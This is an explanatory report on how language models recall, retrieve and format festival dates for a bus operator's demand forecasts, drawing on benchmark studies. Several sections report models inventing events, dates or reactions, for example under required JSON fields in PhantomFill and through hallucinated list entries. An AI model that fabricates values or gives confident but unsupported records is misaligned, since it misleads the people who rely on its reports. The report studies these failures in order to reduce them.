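Models gave the old answers more often when the year was off by five years than when it was off by one or ten. Wallat and colleagues suggest that repeating events such as elections may be responsible. The evidence for this is weak, since a four-year election cycle would not favour a five-year shift.

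The same researchers tested how precisely models can date events. They took Wikipedia descriptions of major events between 1750 and 2023, left out any that mentioned the year, and asked the models for the day, month or year, using 3,000 events for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Day | Month | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 32.9 | 49.9 | 70.5 |
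| Qwen 2.5 | 24.6 | 22.2 | 62.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 75.4 |
| Command R+ | 38.7 | 47.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 77.0 |

Two models did better on days than on months, which is odd because a correct full date includes the correct month. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but every model was much better at giving the year than the exact day, which the bus operator needs.

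All six models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. The six models' scores also do not translate directly to local festivals. A famous battle is easier to date than the Herring Fair because many more documents describe it. But unlike a battle, the fair follows a rule that a model can use to work out its date.

### What a model takes the current year to be

Even a model with better recall cannot know about a programme that the council published after the model's training cutoff. In TiEBe, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, when the models reached their cutoffs. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage over GPT-4o came from more recent training data, which ran to mid-2024 instead of October 2023. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher on the whole test but only 2 points higher on events before 2023.

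Most of the models also declined to answer more often for the later years, which is the right response when the information is missing. They may be less cautious about a festival held every June, since they can fill in a plausible date from previous years. TiEBe does not test this, because all its questions are about events that had already happened.

The operator's request can also cause errors if it uses a relative date such as "next year". In December 2026, that means 2027, but a model whose training data ends earlier may treat 2025 as the current year and list festivals for 2026, all of which are over.

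van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the present in two ways. One was to ask for the current year. The other was to give the model phrases such as "In 2019 there" and see whether it continued with "was" or "were", or with "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense became less likely than the others showed where the model placed the present. In 13 models that had only been through pretraining, this year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data.

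The researchers then told models what year it was and repeated both measurements for 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. A small model trained to use such instructions stated the correct year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Newer models showed the same gap. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it had been given, but its tenses matched only 53.3% of the time. Every other model tested scored below 40% on tense.

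All of these are open models with at most 27 billion weights, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not ask them for event lists. But their results suggest that a model can state today's date correctly and still treat an event from last summer as upcoming. The operator should therefore give the date of the request and also write "2027" instead of "next year". Wallat and colleagues found that models lost between 28% and 50% of their previously correct answers when a year such as "2019" was replaced with a phrase such as "5 years ago". Naming the year makes clear which dates are wanted, but it gives the model no information about what the council has planned.

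### Asking for a list

The operator asks for every festival day in Marlhaven in 2027, so the model has to recall the festivals' names as well as their dates. This resembles the reverse questions in the study by Calderon and colleagues. A council page is likely to name the Herring Fair first and then give its place and date, while the operator gives the place and year and asks for the fair. Without reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. The models did not have this difficulty when they could choose from several answers. A model might therefore leave the Herring Fair out of a list but recognise it when the operator mentions it by name.

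Models also hallucinate more often when they write freely than when they select from a few fixed options, according to *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field by Alansari and Luqman (2025). The request for festival days offers no fixed options and does not specify when the model should stop.

If the model that can reliably recall 12 of Marlhaven's 20 festival days lists only those, its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. If it adds eight guesses, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, it adds on average two real festival days and six false ones. Precision then falls to 70% and recall rises to 70%. A test that rewards complete lists would give the second answer a higher score, just as ordinary tests reward guessing a date over leaving a blank.

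The way models write probably adds to the pressure to keep listing events. After a dozen entries in the same format, another entry is a likely continuation, especially if the operator has mentioned that the town has 20 festival days. Many coastal towns have a regatta, a carnival or a lantern parade, so a model can easily produce a plausible name even if it has no memory of such an event in Marlhaven. The search prompt in TFRBench relieves some of this pressure by allowing the model to answer "None". The operator could also say that a short or empty list is acceptable, and leave out the number 20.

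Long lists also give errors more chances to occur. If each record has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a list of 20 will be entirely correct only about 12% of the time. Kalai and colleagues' theory can cover such lists by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but they acknowledge that it would be natural to consider how many falsehoods it contains. Their theorem about rare facts, TiEBe, the event-dating test and the study of stored facts all cover questions with a single answer, so none of them measures how many false records a request for a list adds. The operator could measure this by asking the same model for five, ten, 20 and 40 past festival days and comparing each list with the council's old programmes.

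## What changes when the model reads sources

A language model that cannot recall the Marlhaven council's 2027 festival programme can still read it if software fetches it first. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches for relevant documents, adds them to the model's input and instructs the model to answer from them. The operator's list of events then depends on which pages the search returns and how accurate they are.

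### How retrieval answers a question about events

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, describe one such system in detail. They copied two months of New York City events from the ticket seller Ticketmaster and built a chat tool that could recommend only those events. Their first catalogue held 4,066 events for April and May 2026. The tool works in four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program converts each event's entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
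2. When a user writes a message, a language model decides whether it is a request for events. If it is, the model combines it with the earlier conversation into one search query, so "may 6" followed by "sports" becomes "sports events on may 6".
3. The program converts the query into an embedding too, and keeps the entries whose numbers are close enough to it. It then removes events on the wrong weekday or in the wrong month, if the query names one.
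4. A language model reads the remaining entries and writes a short reply, followed by the identification numbers of the events that fit. The program deletes any number that is not in the catalogue and displays the matching entries.

Searching by meaning can find events that a word search would miss. For example, the query "live jazz music" finds Jim Caruso's Cast Party, a weekly music night at a jazz club, although the event's name shares no words with the query.

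On the open web, a search engine takes the place of the catalogue. The Marlhaven operator's request might become several queries, such as "Marlhaven festivals 2027" and "Marlhaven council events June 2027". A program downloads the resulting pages, picks out the relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes the event records. But the program cannot delete invented events as the New York tool does, because the web has no complete list of real events to check against.

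Retrieval improves answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) gave web search to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and tested it on 86 questions, such as who held a role between two dates. A second model, acting as judge, rated the answers from the system with search better on 72 questions and the answers from memory better on four, with ten ties. *How LLMs React to Industrial Spatio-Temporal Data?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 100,000 traffic incident records from Vienna and found that retrieval reduces some types of error about place and time.

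### Five conditions for trusting the answer

The case for trusting a model with sources seems simple, since a model that reads the date does not have to remember it. But the argument works only if all of these statements are true:

- The search finds the right page.
- The page is true.
- The page is current.
- The model reads the page correctly.
- The record contains only what the page supports.

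One failure is enough to make a record wrong or leave an event out. If each of the five statements holds 95% of the time when the ones before it hold, a figure chosen only for illustration, all five hold for 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of events. The system then gets almost a quarter of events wrong or misses them, even though it is fairly reliable at every step.

### Finding the right page

Retrieval misses some events even in a small, clean catalogue. Allu and Kagan picked an event at random 1,000 times from each of two catalogues. Each time, they asked for it by category, date and one or two distinctive words from its title. An ordinary filter, which matches dates and words exactly, found the event every time. The chat tool found it 96.9% of the time in one catalogue and 98.5% in the other. In some of the failures, the model stopped writing its list before it reached the event. In others, the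 search had already dropped the event, either because the query was worded too differently from the entry or because of the date filter.

These questions were easy because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The Marlhaven operator does not know all the town's events by name, and people searching without a list tend to look too narrowly. In the main experiment, 362 residents of New York and New Jersey each chose an event they would like to attend. Those with only the chat tool searched an average of 1.10 of the catalogue's three broad categories, compared with 1.87 for those with filter menus. The chat-only group also made about twice as many searches for things not in the catalogue. One person asked for "food related events", although the catalogue covered only music, sport, and arts and theatre.

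An operator who searches only for "festivals" could miss a regatta or a road race. A program can widen the search by running a separate query for each type of event in each month. Six types would take 72 queries for the year, which a program can run easily but a person would find tedious.

Sometimes the search does not run. Haque and colleagues used up their quota with a commercial search service during their tests, and the system gave no answer to 64 of the 150 questions about dated roles. When a search fails this way, an event program should report the failure and stop. If it lets the model answer from memory instead, the operator will receive a list that looks normal but is not based on any sources.

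### Whether the page is true

Retrieval cannot correct a false page, such as a travel agency's poster for the Jurilovca festival.

One remedy is to rank sources by trustworthiness. Haque and colleagues built a system that first searches trusted archives on the subject of the question, such as medical or legal databases. If it finds nothing useful there, it searches the general web, and if that fails too, it declines to answer. For events, the trusted sources could be organisers, venues and the council.

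This order has a serious weakness when the question is whether an event exists. The trusted sources will never contain anything about an invented festival, so the system will always move on to the general web, where it may find the false poster. The council's silence about a festival it would normally organise is a reason for doubt, but the system responds only by searching elsewhere. The operator can avoid this by having someone check anything found only on the general web before it is used in the forecast.

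### Whether the page is current

A search limited to recent pages sounds like a good way to exclude old programmes. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain that the date filters of search engines such as Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo are highly unreliable, for three reasons:

- People update web pages without changing the publication date that the page reports.
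- A page can contain an old article surrounded by newer material, such as comments, advertisements and sidebars.
- The search engine may simply not know when a page first appeared.

In one example, a search for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, was limited to results from January to September 2024. It returned a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. The evidence consists of examples like this one, which show that the date filters let later information through but do not measure how often.

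The main danger in forecasting next year is an old page that looks new. If the council corrects a telephone number on its 2026 programme in November, the page may pass a filter for pages updated in the past month, even though all its dates are for the wrong year. The operator should therefore ignore the page's age and require the year 2027 to appear with the event's date. Even then, the event may have been cancelled in a notice on another page.

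In a test on past years, the danger is look-ahead leakage, where the model reads information from after the forecast date. If the organisers of Burlington's Festival of Fools added their February 2025 cancellation to an existing page without changing its date, a search limited to pages dated before that month could still return the cancellation.

A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when every page has the correct date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020. One prominent result was an article about how the Electoral College works. The article revealed nothing about the future, but it matched the query only because of the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. Similarly, a search for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018 ranked the city's Institute of Virology highly, although it became internationally famous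 only during the pandemic. A small festival that later became well known could also rise in the results and seem easier to find than it was at the time.

Some researchers add a filter that discards any article with obviously later information. The filter misses some of these articles, and it can also distort the test. The original version of an article might have misled a forecaster, for example by reporting that a festival would go ahead. If someone later adds that the festival was cancelled, the filter removes the whole article, so the method is never tested on the misleading version. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only sources with clear and reliable dates, or keeping a separate collection of documents for each period. For leakage through the ranking, they suggest a simple word-matching search or an older embedding model, although either may give much worse results.

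Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one such collection in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. It has an average of 20,000 stored documents per forecasting question, all from before the question's date. The Marlhaven operator can build a much smaller collection by saving a dated copy of every page the model reads. After a year, these copies will show what was public on each day.

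The model's memory can also leak information from after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it reported no known meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a possible visit. The safest test uses only events from after the model's release.

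### Reading the page correctly

A model can still write the wrong record when the right page is in its input. Haque and colleagues examined the 65 questions on which the judge preferred the model's answer from memory to the answer from the system with search. In about 30 cases, the answer from memory was already good enough that searching added little, and in about 12 the search system's answer was too long and hedged. Some questions had more than one cause. The table shows the other causes, with an invented example of what each might do to an event list.

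| What went wrong | Approximate number of cases | What it could do to Marlhaven's list |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepted a false assumption in the question | 14 | Give a date for a Lantern Parade because the operator asked when it was |
| Other material in the documents distracted the model | 9 | Give the fair the date of the regatta described below it |
| The year, unit or basis of a number did not match | 5 | Enter a weekend's total attendance as one day's |
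| The model misread a table or list | 4 | Take the date from the wrong row of the programme |

The false assumptions matter most for events. When a question implied that the footballer Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, the system found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed a second one. When asked who held a role in a certain period, it sometimes inferred the answer from what the person did before or after, without evidence for the period itself. A model that finds the 2026 festival programme could make the same kind of mistake when asked about 2027.

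Haque and colleagues propose checking whether a question has a valid premise before searching for the answer. The operator can also word the question to allow for a "no", for example by asking "Is there a Lantern Parade in Marlhaven in 2027, and if so, when?" instead of "When is the 2027 Lantern Parade?"

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models probably misread tables much less often. They may still answer as if a false assumption in a question were true, since this depends partly on the question's wording. Newer models also need suitable instructions. During a pilot of the New York tool, the model's replies sometimes reported soccer events when the retrieved entries were basketball games. Allu and Kagan made the search stricter and instructed the model to disclose when it had found almost nothing. In a second pilot with 32 people, the most obvious failures no longer occurred.

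### Keeping to what the page supports

Models often add details that are not in their sources. Haque and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the documents the system had retrieved. The documents did not support 13.6% of the claims in answers about dated roles, 15.1% in answers about common misconceptions, 15.5% in answers to the 34 current-events questions that had a factual answer, and 21.2% in answers to general questions. The figure for global statistics was 33.1%, which the researchers attribute to small differences in units or in the year of the data, since these count heavily when an answer contains only two or three claims.

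These unsupported claims remained even though the system checks its own answers. It accepts an answer when its support score reaches a threshold, such as the researchers' example of 70. A similar rule would be too lenient for event records. The Herring Fair's record has six fields, so if the council's page supports five and the model invents the expected size, 83% of the record has support. It would pass, and the invented number would enter the forecast.

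The remedy is grounding, which means tying each stated fact to a source that supports it. In an event record, each field needs its own source, preferably with the sentence the model relied on. The model should also be allowed to leave a field empty, because many council pages give a date but no expected attendance.

To save time and money, the system also answers from memory first and skips the search if it is confident enough, which it did for 20% of the general questions. This would be risky for event lists, because a model that has learned a lot about last year's fair may be confident about next year's date without evidence for it. The operator should require a search every time.

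### Confining the model to a trusted store

The alternative to open search is to limit the model to a maintained database of events. The model then has far less to search, and strangers cannot add false pages, but the operator must rely on the maintainer to keep the database accurate and complete.

EventCast, ByteDance's forecasting system, applies this approach extensively. Its database holds sales campaigns, holidays, rules for discounts and seller incentives, and daily reports that staff write in shorthand. Staff keep these records to run the promotions, so they have good reason to enter the dates correctly. The records still contain spelling mistakes such as "rebte" for "rebate", which an exact word search would miss but a language model can usually understand.

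For each country and date, the language model receives only that country's general rules and that day's reports, and answers a fixed set of questions. In the published example, the questions are whether the date falls within a holiday, which day of the holiday it is, whether the holiday covers a state or the whole country, and which campaigns and free-shipping offers are running. The questions about holidays and incentives each have a set answer for "none", which leaves the model less room to invent an event than an open request for a list would. A program passes a summary of the answers to the forecasting model.

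Hu and colleagues compared forecasts with and without this information on days affected by events. The information reduced the average error from 1.551 to 0.673 (57%) for forecasts one day ahead, and from 3.625 to 0.624 (83%) for forecasts four days ahead. These errors are on a scale that hides the company's actual sales. The text of the article reports reductions of 67% and 87%, which do not match the errors in its own table.

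The same summaries also reduced the four-day-ahead error of ChronosX, a forecasting model from other researchers, from 3.854 to 1.324, so the benefit does not depend entirely on EventCast's design. But two other models did worse with the summaries when forecasting one day ahead. The experiments do not show how often the language model misreads the database, or whether staff could have achieved the same result by coding the events by hand.

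EventCast also forecasts only one to four days ahead, because the company settles the details of many promotions shortly before they begin. An event store can be excellent for this week but contain nearly nothing for next summer, the period the Marlhaven operator most needs it to cover.

*SeMob* starts from the calendars of large Californian venues, such as the Rose Bowl stadium, and from local event listings. One language-model agent extracts the time and place of each event. Another uses these details to search for tweets from the preceding month, which may describe an opening ceremony or show how much interest the event is attracting. Because the tweets add information about events already listed, a rumour on social media is less likely to be recorded as an event.

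The researchers collected 911 events over a year and forecast the next hour's traffic near the venues. For sensors within three kilometres, the average error was 7% to 14% lower than that of the best model without event information, depending on the hours around the event and how they divided the data. According to *SeMob*, the method works best for large planned events with plenty of text about them, and small or poorly documented events need more study. Nearly all of Marlhaven's events are small or poorly documented.

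The forecasting system at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi gets its events from outside sources, not from its language model. Holiday dates come from the government's official schedule and apply to the whole country, while special events apply to individual counties. *Enhancing Ride-Hailing Forecasting at DiDi with Multi-View Geospatial Representation Learning* names the ticketing site Damai as the source of the special events, which fall into 12 types, including concerts, marathons, beer festivals, civil service examinations and International Women's Day. A ticketing site is an unlikely source for examination dates, so DiDi presumably took those from elsewhere.

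DiDi tested the system in 392 counties. Removing the information about rain, holidays and special events worsened the forecasts more than removing either of the other two parts tested. DiDi gives no separate figure for events, so much of the benefit may have come from rain. One of the three test months, December 2024, had no Chinese public holiday, so holiday dates could have helped in that month only indirectly, by letting the model separate October's National Day holiday from ordinary days during training.

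The New York catalogue is also a store, and it omits events that a forecaster may need. Allu and Kagan removed free events and kept only those with tickets still available for less than $200. This made sense for an experiment in which participants could win a ticket, but it would be a poor choice for a forecaster. The catalogue would exclude the Herring Fair because it is free, and it would exclude a sold-out concert even though that may be the event that fills the buses.

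The experiment also suggests that a forecaster with a structured catalogue may not need a language model to search it. People who had only the chat tool valued their chosen event at $24.97 on average, compared with $27.93 for those with filter menus and $30.44 for those with both. Only the difference between the chat-only group and the group with both tools was statistically significant. The chat users also took about a minute longer than those with filters. Newer language models did not improve the results, although every version received the same entries from the search and differed only in the reply it wrote. For a bus operator who wants every event on 12 June, a date filter is simpler and will not leave any out. A language model is more useful for turning posters and shorthand notes into catalogue entries.

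### Public holidays

Public holidays are the clearest case for using a store. A holiday library is a small program that returns the public holidays for a country and year, and often for a region. Its developers copy fixed dates from official lists and write rules for those that move. For example, the church calendar determines Easter by arithmetic, so the program can calculate that Easter Sunday falls on 28 March in 2027, and then work out Good Friday and Easter Monday from that date.

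The rules also cover details that a model might overlook, such as substitute public holidays. Christmas Day in 2027 is a Saturday, so if Marlhaven is in England, the substitute holidays will be on Monday 27 and Tuesday 28 December, when commuters will stay at home. A model that has seen 25 December described as Christmas in millions of documents may give only that date.

A language model adds little for public holidays, because governments publish complete lists of them. The same version of a software library returns the same dates every time, and anyone can check them against the official list. If a date is wrong, the developers can correct it for every user. The operator cannot correct a single date in a language model's memory in the same way, and the model may give a different answer when someone rewords the question.

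In EventCast's published example, the language model correctly reasons that a holiday applies only in the Malaysian state of Johor, but a software library with regional holiday lists would return the same answer without any reasoning. The model is better suited to another of EventCast's questions, whether people are likely to shop or travel during the holiday.

Holiday libraries go out of date. In November 2022 the British government announced an extra public holiday on 8 May 2023 for the coronation of King Charles III, and any library installed before then would have lacked it. China's government decides each year which weekend days to make working days, and some Islamic holidays depend on sightings of the moon. The operator should update the library before each round of planning and compare its output with the government's latest list, which takes a few minutes a year for a place like Marlhaven.

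### Open search or a closed store

Festivals are harder because no official list covers all of them. Suppose Marlhaven's council keeps a calendar that organisers can add events to. It contains 13 of next year's 20 festival days, plus one that the organiser cancelled without telling the council. An open search returns 24 days, 18 of them correct.

| Source | Festival days listed | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
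|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council calendar | 14 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 93% | 65% |
| Open search | 24 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 90% |

Each source would give the wrong forecast on eight days of the year. With the calendar, seven of those days are festivals the operator has not planned for, so passengers wait at crowded stops. With open search, six are ordinary days on which extra buses run almost empty. The better source therefore depends on which mistake is worse for the operator.

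Closed stores also differ in how quickly they reflect a cancellation. A ticket seller has to refund its customers, so it usually finds out soon. A tourist board may leave an old entry on its website for months because nobody loses money from the error. Copying a store adds a further delay. If the operator downloads the football club's fixtures in January and the league later moves the 13 March match to April, the copy will still show the old date. Someone therefore needs to update the store, and the operator needs to set a date for replacing any copy.

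The operator can combine sources. Public holidays can come from a library and football matches from the league's fixture list. For festivals, the council's calendar can go directly into the forecast, while the open search supplies leads to check. Suppose the search finds all 13 of the calendar's correct days and omits the cancelled one. The other 11 festival days it finds are not in the calendar, and five of them are real. If the operator telephones the organisers and sorts these 11 correctly, the number of days with a wrong forecast falls from eight to three. One of the three is the cancelled day, which the operator can also remove by confirming each calendar entry shortly before the event.

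## Why errors are hard to see in machine-readable output

Phoning organisers takes time, so the Marlhaven operator would like to call only about doubtful events. In a language model's prose output, the wording often shows which events are doubtful, but in JSON a doubtful event can look exactly like a certain one.

### What a record leaves out

Suppose the model searches the web for next year's festivals and replies in ordinary sentences:

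> The Herring Fair is on Saturday 12 June 2027, according to the council's programme. The regatta is usually in September, but I found no date for 2027. One blog mentions a lantern parade in late October, which I could not confirm.

If the operator's schema has only a name, a date and a size, the same search could produce this instead:

```json
[
  {"name": "Herring Fair", "occurrence_date": "2027-06-12", "expected_size": 2500},
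  {"name": "Regatta", "occurrence_date": "2027-09-12", "expected_size": 1500},
  {"name": "Lantern Parade", "occurrence_date": "2027-10-30", "expected_size": 800}
]
```

All three dates look equally precise, but the model took the fair's date from a council page, guessed the regatta's, and turned a blogger's "late October" into a particular Saturday. The standard date format cannot express "usually in September". If the regatta is equally likely to fall on any weekend day that month, the guess of 12 September has a one-in-eight chance of being right.

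A person may also never read the JSON answer. Someone who read the prose would probably call the sailing club about the regatta and look for a second source on the parade. A program treats all three days as festival days. If the regatta takes place on 18 September, the operator will have extra buses on the 12th and too few on the 18th.

Developers often tell models to leave such remarks out. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, includes a typical instruction that forbids "any prose, explanation, or commentary". Such an instruction makes sense when a program cannot read JSON with a sentence in front of it, but it also excludes remarks like the one about the regatta.

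### Valid records and true records

A program that receives the list usually checks it against the schema to see whether the required fields are present and each value has the right type. A record that passes can still be false. For example, the check would accept either 12 June or 19 June as the date of the Herring Fair.

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example in which an invoice contains the date 12 February 2024 but the model's record has "2024-02-31". A program that checks only the pattern of digits would accept this. A program that also checks whether the date exists would reject it, but would still accept a wrong date that does exist, such as 13 February.

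*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and measured how often answers that fitted the schema were wrong. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values in them were correct. On questions about short text passages, it got every value right in just under half of its answers. On meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of the values right. In one transcript, the target customers for a product were aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", an error that can't be detected from the record alone.

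These figures overstate the errors somewhat, because the scoring required an exact match. A model that wrote "United States" instead of "American" got no credit, nor did one that listed the right values in the wrong order. For event dates, however, an exact match is the right standard. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn PDF documents into JSON, found an even larger gap in one subject area, where 90% of the output was valid but only 12.5% passed the content test.

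Forecasting systems have similar checks of form. The Trip.com system that Liao and colleagues describe rejects any revision that changes past data or falls outside the forecast period. A revision that wrongly assumes a cancelled festival will take place would pass both checks.

### Required fields and invented values

The operator's schema requires a date for the regatta, but none has been announced. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when asked for information they don't have. It gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted, so any description of the reaction was invented.

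Each model answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and in JSON that required an answer in every field. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of answers with an invented reaction.

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
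| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction every time it had no option to decline, but almost never when it had one. Claude Haiku instead ignored the required format and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields. Claude Opus usually refused too. Such a refusal stops the program, but the operator then knows that something went wrong.

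In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases, but never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available", whereas the mood field accepted only a few fixed values. Fields for an event's date and expected size also leave no room for such a note.

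Allowing an empty answer does not help every model. All nine open (freely downloadable) models in the study still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of cases. Telling models not to guess reduced invention in prose from 39% to 4%, but when the output had required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, although this test had only ten trials per model.

The study has a single author, used artificial posts and tickets, and did not ask for event dates. Newer models have come out since. Results also may not carry over from one subject to another. Claude Sonnet invented the public's reaction in 90% of cases with required fields, but never invented anything about the customer. The operator therefore needs to test the chosen model on events.

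Published schemas and prompts sometimes lead models to make up values. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a language model to estimate how sports fans would rate a game day. Its schema includes an instruction to return null, JSON's empty value, if the evidence is too weak. But it also requires the rating to be a whole number, so a program that enforced the schema strictly would reject the null. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to fill a missing required field with the first allowed value listed, unless the schema sets a default. If Marlhaven's list of categories began with "festival", an event of unknown type would be recorded as a festival and add 400 passengers to the forecast.

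### Does a required format make answers less accurate?

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less well when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. More recent studies distinguish between asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it with constrained decoding, which the 2024 dispute tended to mix. In constrained decoding, software blocks any text that would break the schema as the model writes.

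*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the effects of requesting a format and of enforcing it with software, using mathematics, science and logic questions. Six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when they answered in JSON.

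In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt the same and changed only the enforcement of the output format. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, and they offer a proof of why. Suppose a model would give the right answer 60% of the time, a wrong but valid answer 20%, and an unreadable answer 20%. If software blocks the unreadable answers, the chance of the right one rises to 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

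The proof assumes that the schema allows the right answer. For the regatta, the right answer is that the club has not announced a date. Suppose the model would write this 70% of the time and guess a date 30% of the time. A schema that accepts only dates blocks the right answer, so the model guesses every time. Enforcing a schema can improve answers to arithmetic problems and still cause invented dates. Nguyen and colleagues tested mathematics problems and word puzzles, all of which had answers, so their results do not conflict with Usman's.

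Other evidence also suggests that enforcement has little effect on accuracy when the answer exists. When Singh and colleagues added enforcement for three models reading meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

With a recent commercial model, invented values are therefore a bigger concern than weaker reasoning. With an open model, it may help to ask for a prose answer and convert it to JSON in a second step. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. It roughly doubles the text the model writes, but the operator can keep the prose, including the remark that the regatta has no date yet.

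### When an empty list means a failed search

The operator asks about November and receives `[]`, an empty list. The model may have searched properly and found no festivals. But some programs also return an empty list when the search service is down, when the account has used up its quota, or when they cannot read the model's reply. Whatever the cause, the festival feature is 0 for all of November.

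Some scoring methods treat different kinds of empty answer as the same. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, does not distinguish null from an empty list. That is reasonable when the document is available and the only question is what it contains, but the bus operator also needs to know whether the search took place.

### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Adding a confidence score to each event seems an easy way to restore the hedges. The model could give the fair 0.98, the regatta 0.3 and the parade 0.1, and the operator could call to check the events with low scores.

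Self-reported confidence scores contain information about which answers are right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 99 trivia questions and had them state their confidence in the same JSON reply. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. The study also left out facts that change over time, such as the date of next year's regatta.

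The exact scores are less dependable than their order. When the researchers asked the models to rate the same answers again with a reworded prompt, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An operator who accepts every event above 0.8 would therefore accept a somewhat different list after rewording the prompt.

Models also differ greatly in how closely their stated probabilities match the results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would average 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored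 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

The confidence stated by small models can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal signal of whether it is right is almost unrelated to the confidence it states, which may explain this.

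The test most similar to reading event pages used shop receipts. Gurram (2026) collected 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts for *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*. Of these values, 49% were correct. A correct value had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one about 85% of the time, so stated confidence was useful for telling them apart, but less so than in the trivia test.

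Gurram also tested a common way of deciding which values to accept. A developer combines the stated confidence with other signals into one score, then uses receipts with known answers to choose a cut-off that should keep errors among accepted values below 10%. On new receipts, the error rate exceeded 10% in half of the trials, though it averaged only 10.5%. One reason is that a model that misreads part of a receipt often gets several values wrong. Similarly, a model that mistakes the council's 2026 programme for the 2027 one could confidently misdate every festival on it.

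Asking a model to abstain when unsure can also fail if the text it is given is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports this failure in small models, which were given a JSON format that let them choose between "answer" and "abstain" and state their confidence.

The operator can reasonably use stated confidence to decide whom to call first, but a high score is not a good reason to skip a call. Checking whether a value appears in the source also helps. In Gurram's data, values that a program could find in the receipt were correct 35 percentage points more often than values it could not find.

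### A better schema

An improved schema lets the model leave values empty and keeps the evidence next to the event. For the regatta, the result could look like this:

```json
{
  "search_status": "completed",
  "pages_read": 14,
  "events": [
    {
      "name": "Marlhaven Regatta",
      "occurrence_date": null,
      "announcement_date": null,
      "place": "Marlhaven",
      "category": "festival",
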